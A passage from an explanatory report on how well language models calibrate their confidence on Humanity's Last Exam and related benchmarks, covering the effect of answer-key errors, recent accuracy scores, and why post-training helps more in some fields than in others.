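That halving of the error may not mean that the model expresses doubt any better. A model that stated 94% confidence in every answer would also have an error of 39 at this accuracy, because it is right more often than the 2025 models were. Models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much doubt they express. The next two models on the leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error, so the first must average 67% or less, while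 the second could average as much as 97%.

Faulty questions also affect the results. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and the exam's creators partly replicated the finding. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and tested the same models again:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
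|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Revised questions only | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74 | 45 |

In both rows, the error fell by almost exactly as much as accuracy rose. This would happen if the model stated nearly the same high confidence both times and the corrections showed that more of its answers were right. Mistakes in the answer key caused some of its apparent overconfidence, but the model was still far too confident after they were corrected.

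Accuracy has improved more clearly than calibration. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, accuracy on the exam rose by 30 percentage points in one year. On HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 72.2%. Half of those questions mainly test knowledge and the other half reasoning, so the total score doesn't show how much of the progress came from knowing more facts.

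### Where alignment training helps most and least

Three properties could explain much of the difference between fields: how much the field depends on rare facts, how easily someone can check an answer, and how quickly the facts change. The ratings and explanation below are an interpretation, because none of the studies described here varied one property while keeping the others the same.

| Kind of question | Dependence on rare facts | Cost of checking an answer | Speed of change |
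|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics and programming problems | Low | Low, because a program can do it | Slow in mathematics, faster for software libraries |
| Chemistry | Mixed | Low for calculations, high if it takes an experiment | Slow for properties of known compounds |
| General medical advice | Low to moderate | High, because physicians often disagree | Moderate |
| Unusual drug doses | High | Low with a reference table, high if the evidence is in a few articles | Moderate |
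| Court cases | High | Low for whether a case exists, higher for what it means | Old rulings stay the same, but later ones can overturn them |

Training after pretraining seems to help most in mathematics and programming, where answers depend mainly on method and are easy to check. General medical advice is harder to check, but much of it depends on common knowledge and good conduct, such as asking about a missing detail. Physicians can write rubrics that cover both, which may explain why scores for medical advice have risen so much. This training should help with chemistry calculations as it does with mathematics, but much less with recalling obscure properties of compounds.

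A program can check a citation against a database almost instantly. As with drug doses, this makes it easier to train a model to decline than to teach it the missing cases. If this explanation is right, invented cases should become rare sooner than misdescribed ones, because a developer has to pay someone to read an opinion before penalizing the model for misdescribing it. Researchers could test this by measuring both kinds of error in the same legal tools over several years.

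AA-Omniscience provides some evidence that how much a model knows is separate from how often it declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were clearly more accurate but not consistently less likely to guess. Developers can therefore change how often a model declines without making it larger. The comparison can't show which stage of training made the difference, because the models also differed in their pretraining data and design.

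Facts that change quickly are difficult even for a model that has learned to abstain. Abstention training usually teaches a model to decline questions it got wrong during training. If a court later overturns a ruling, or a new guideline changes a dose, the model may still give the old answer with the confidence it learned when that answer was correct, and it can correct the answer only with new information.
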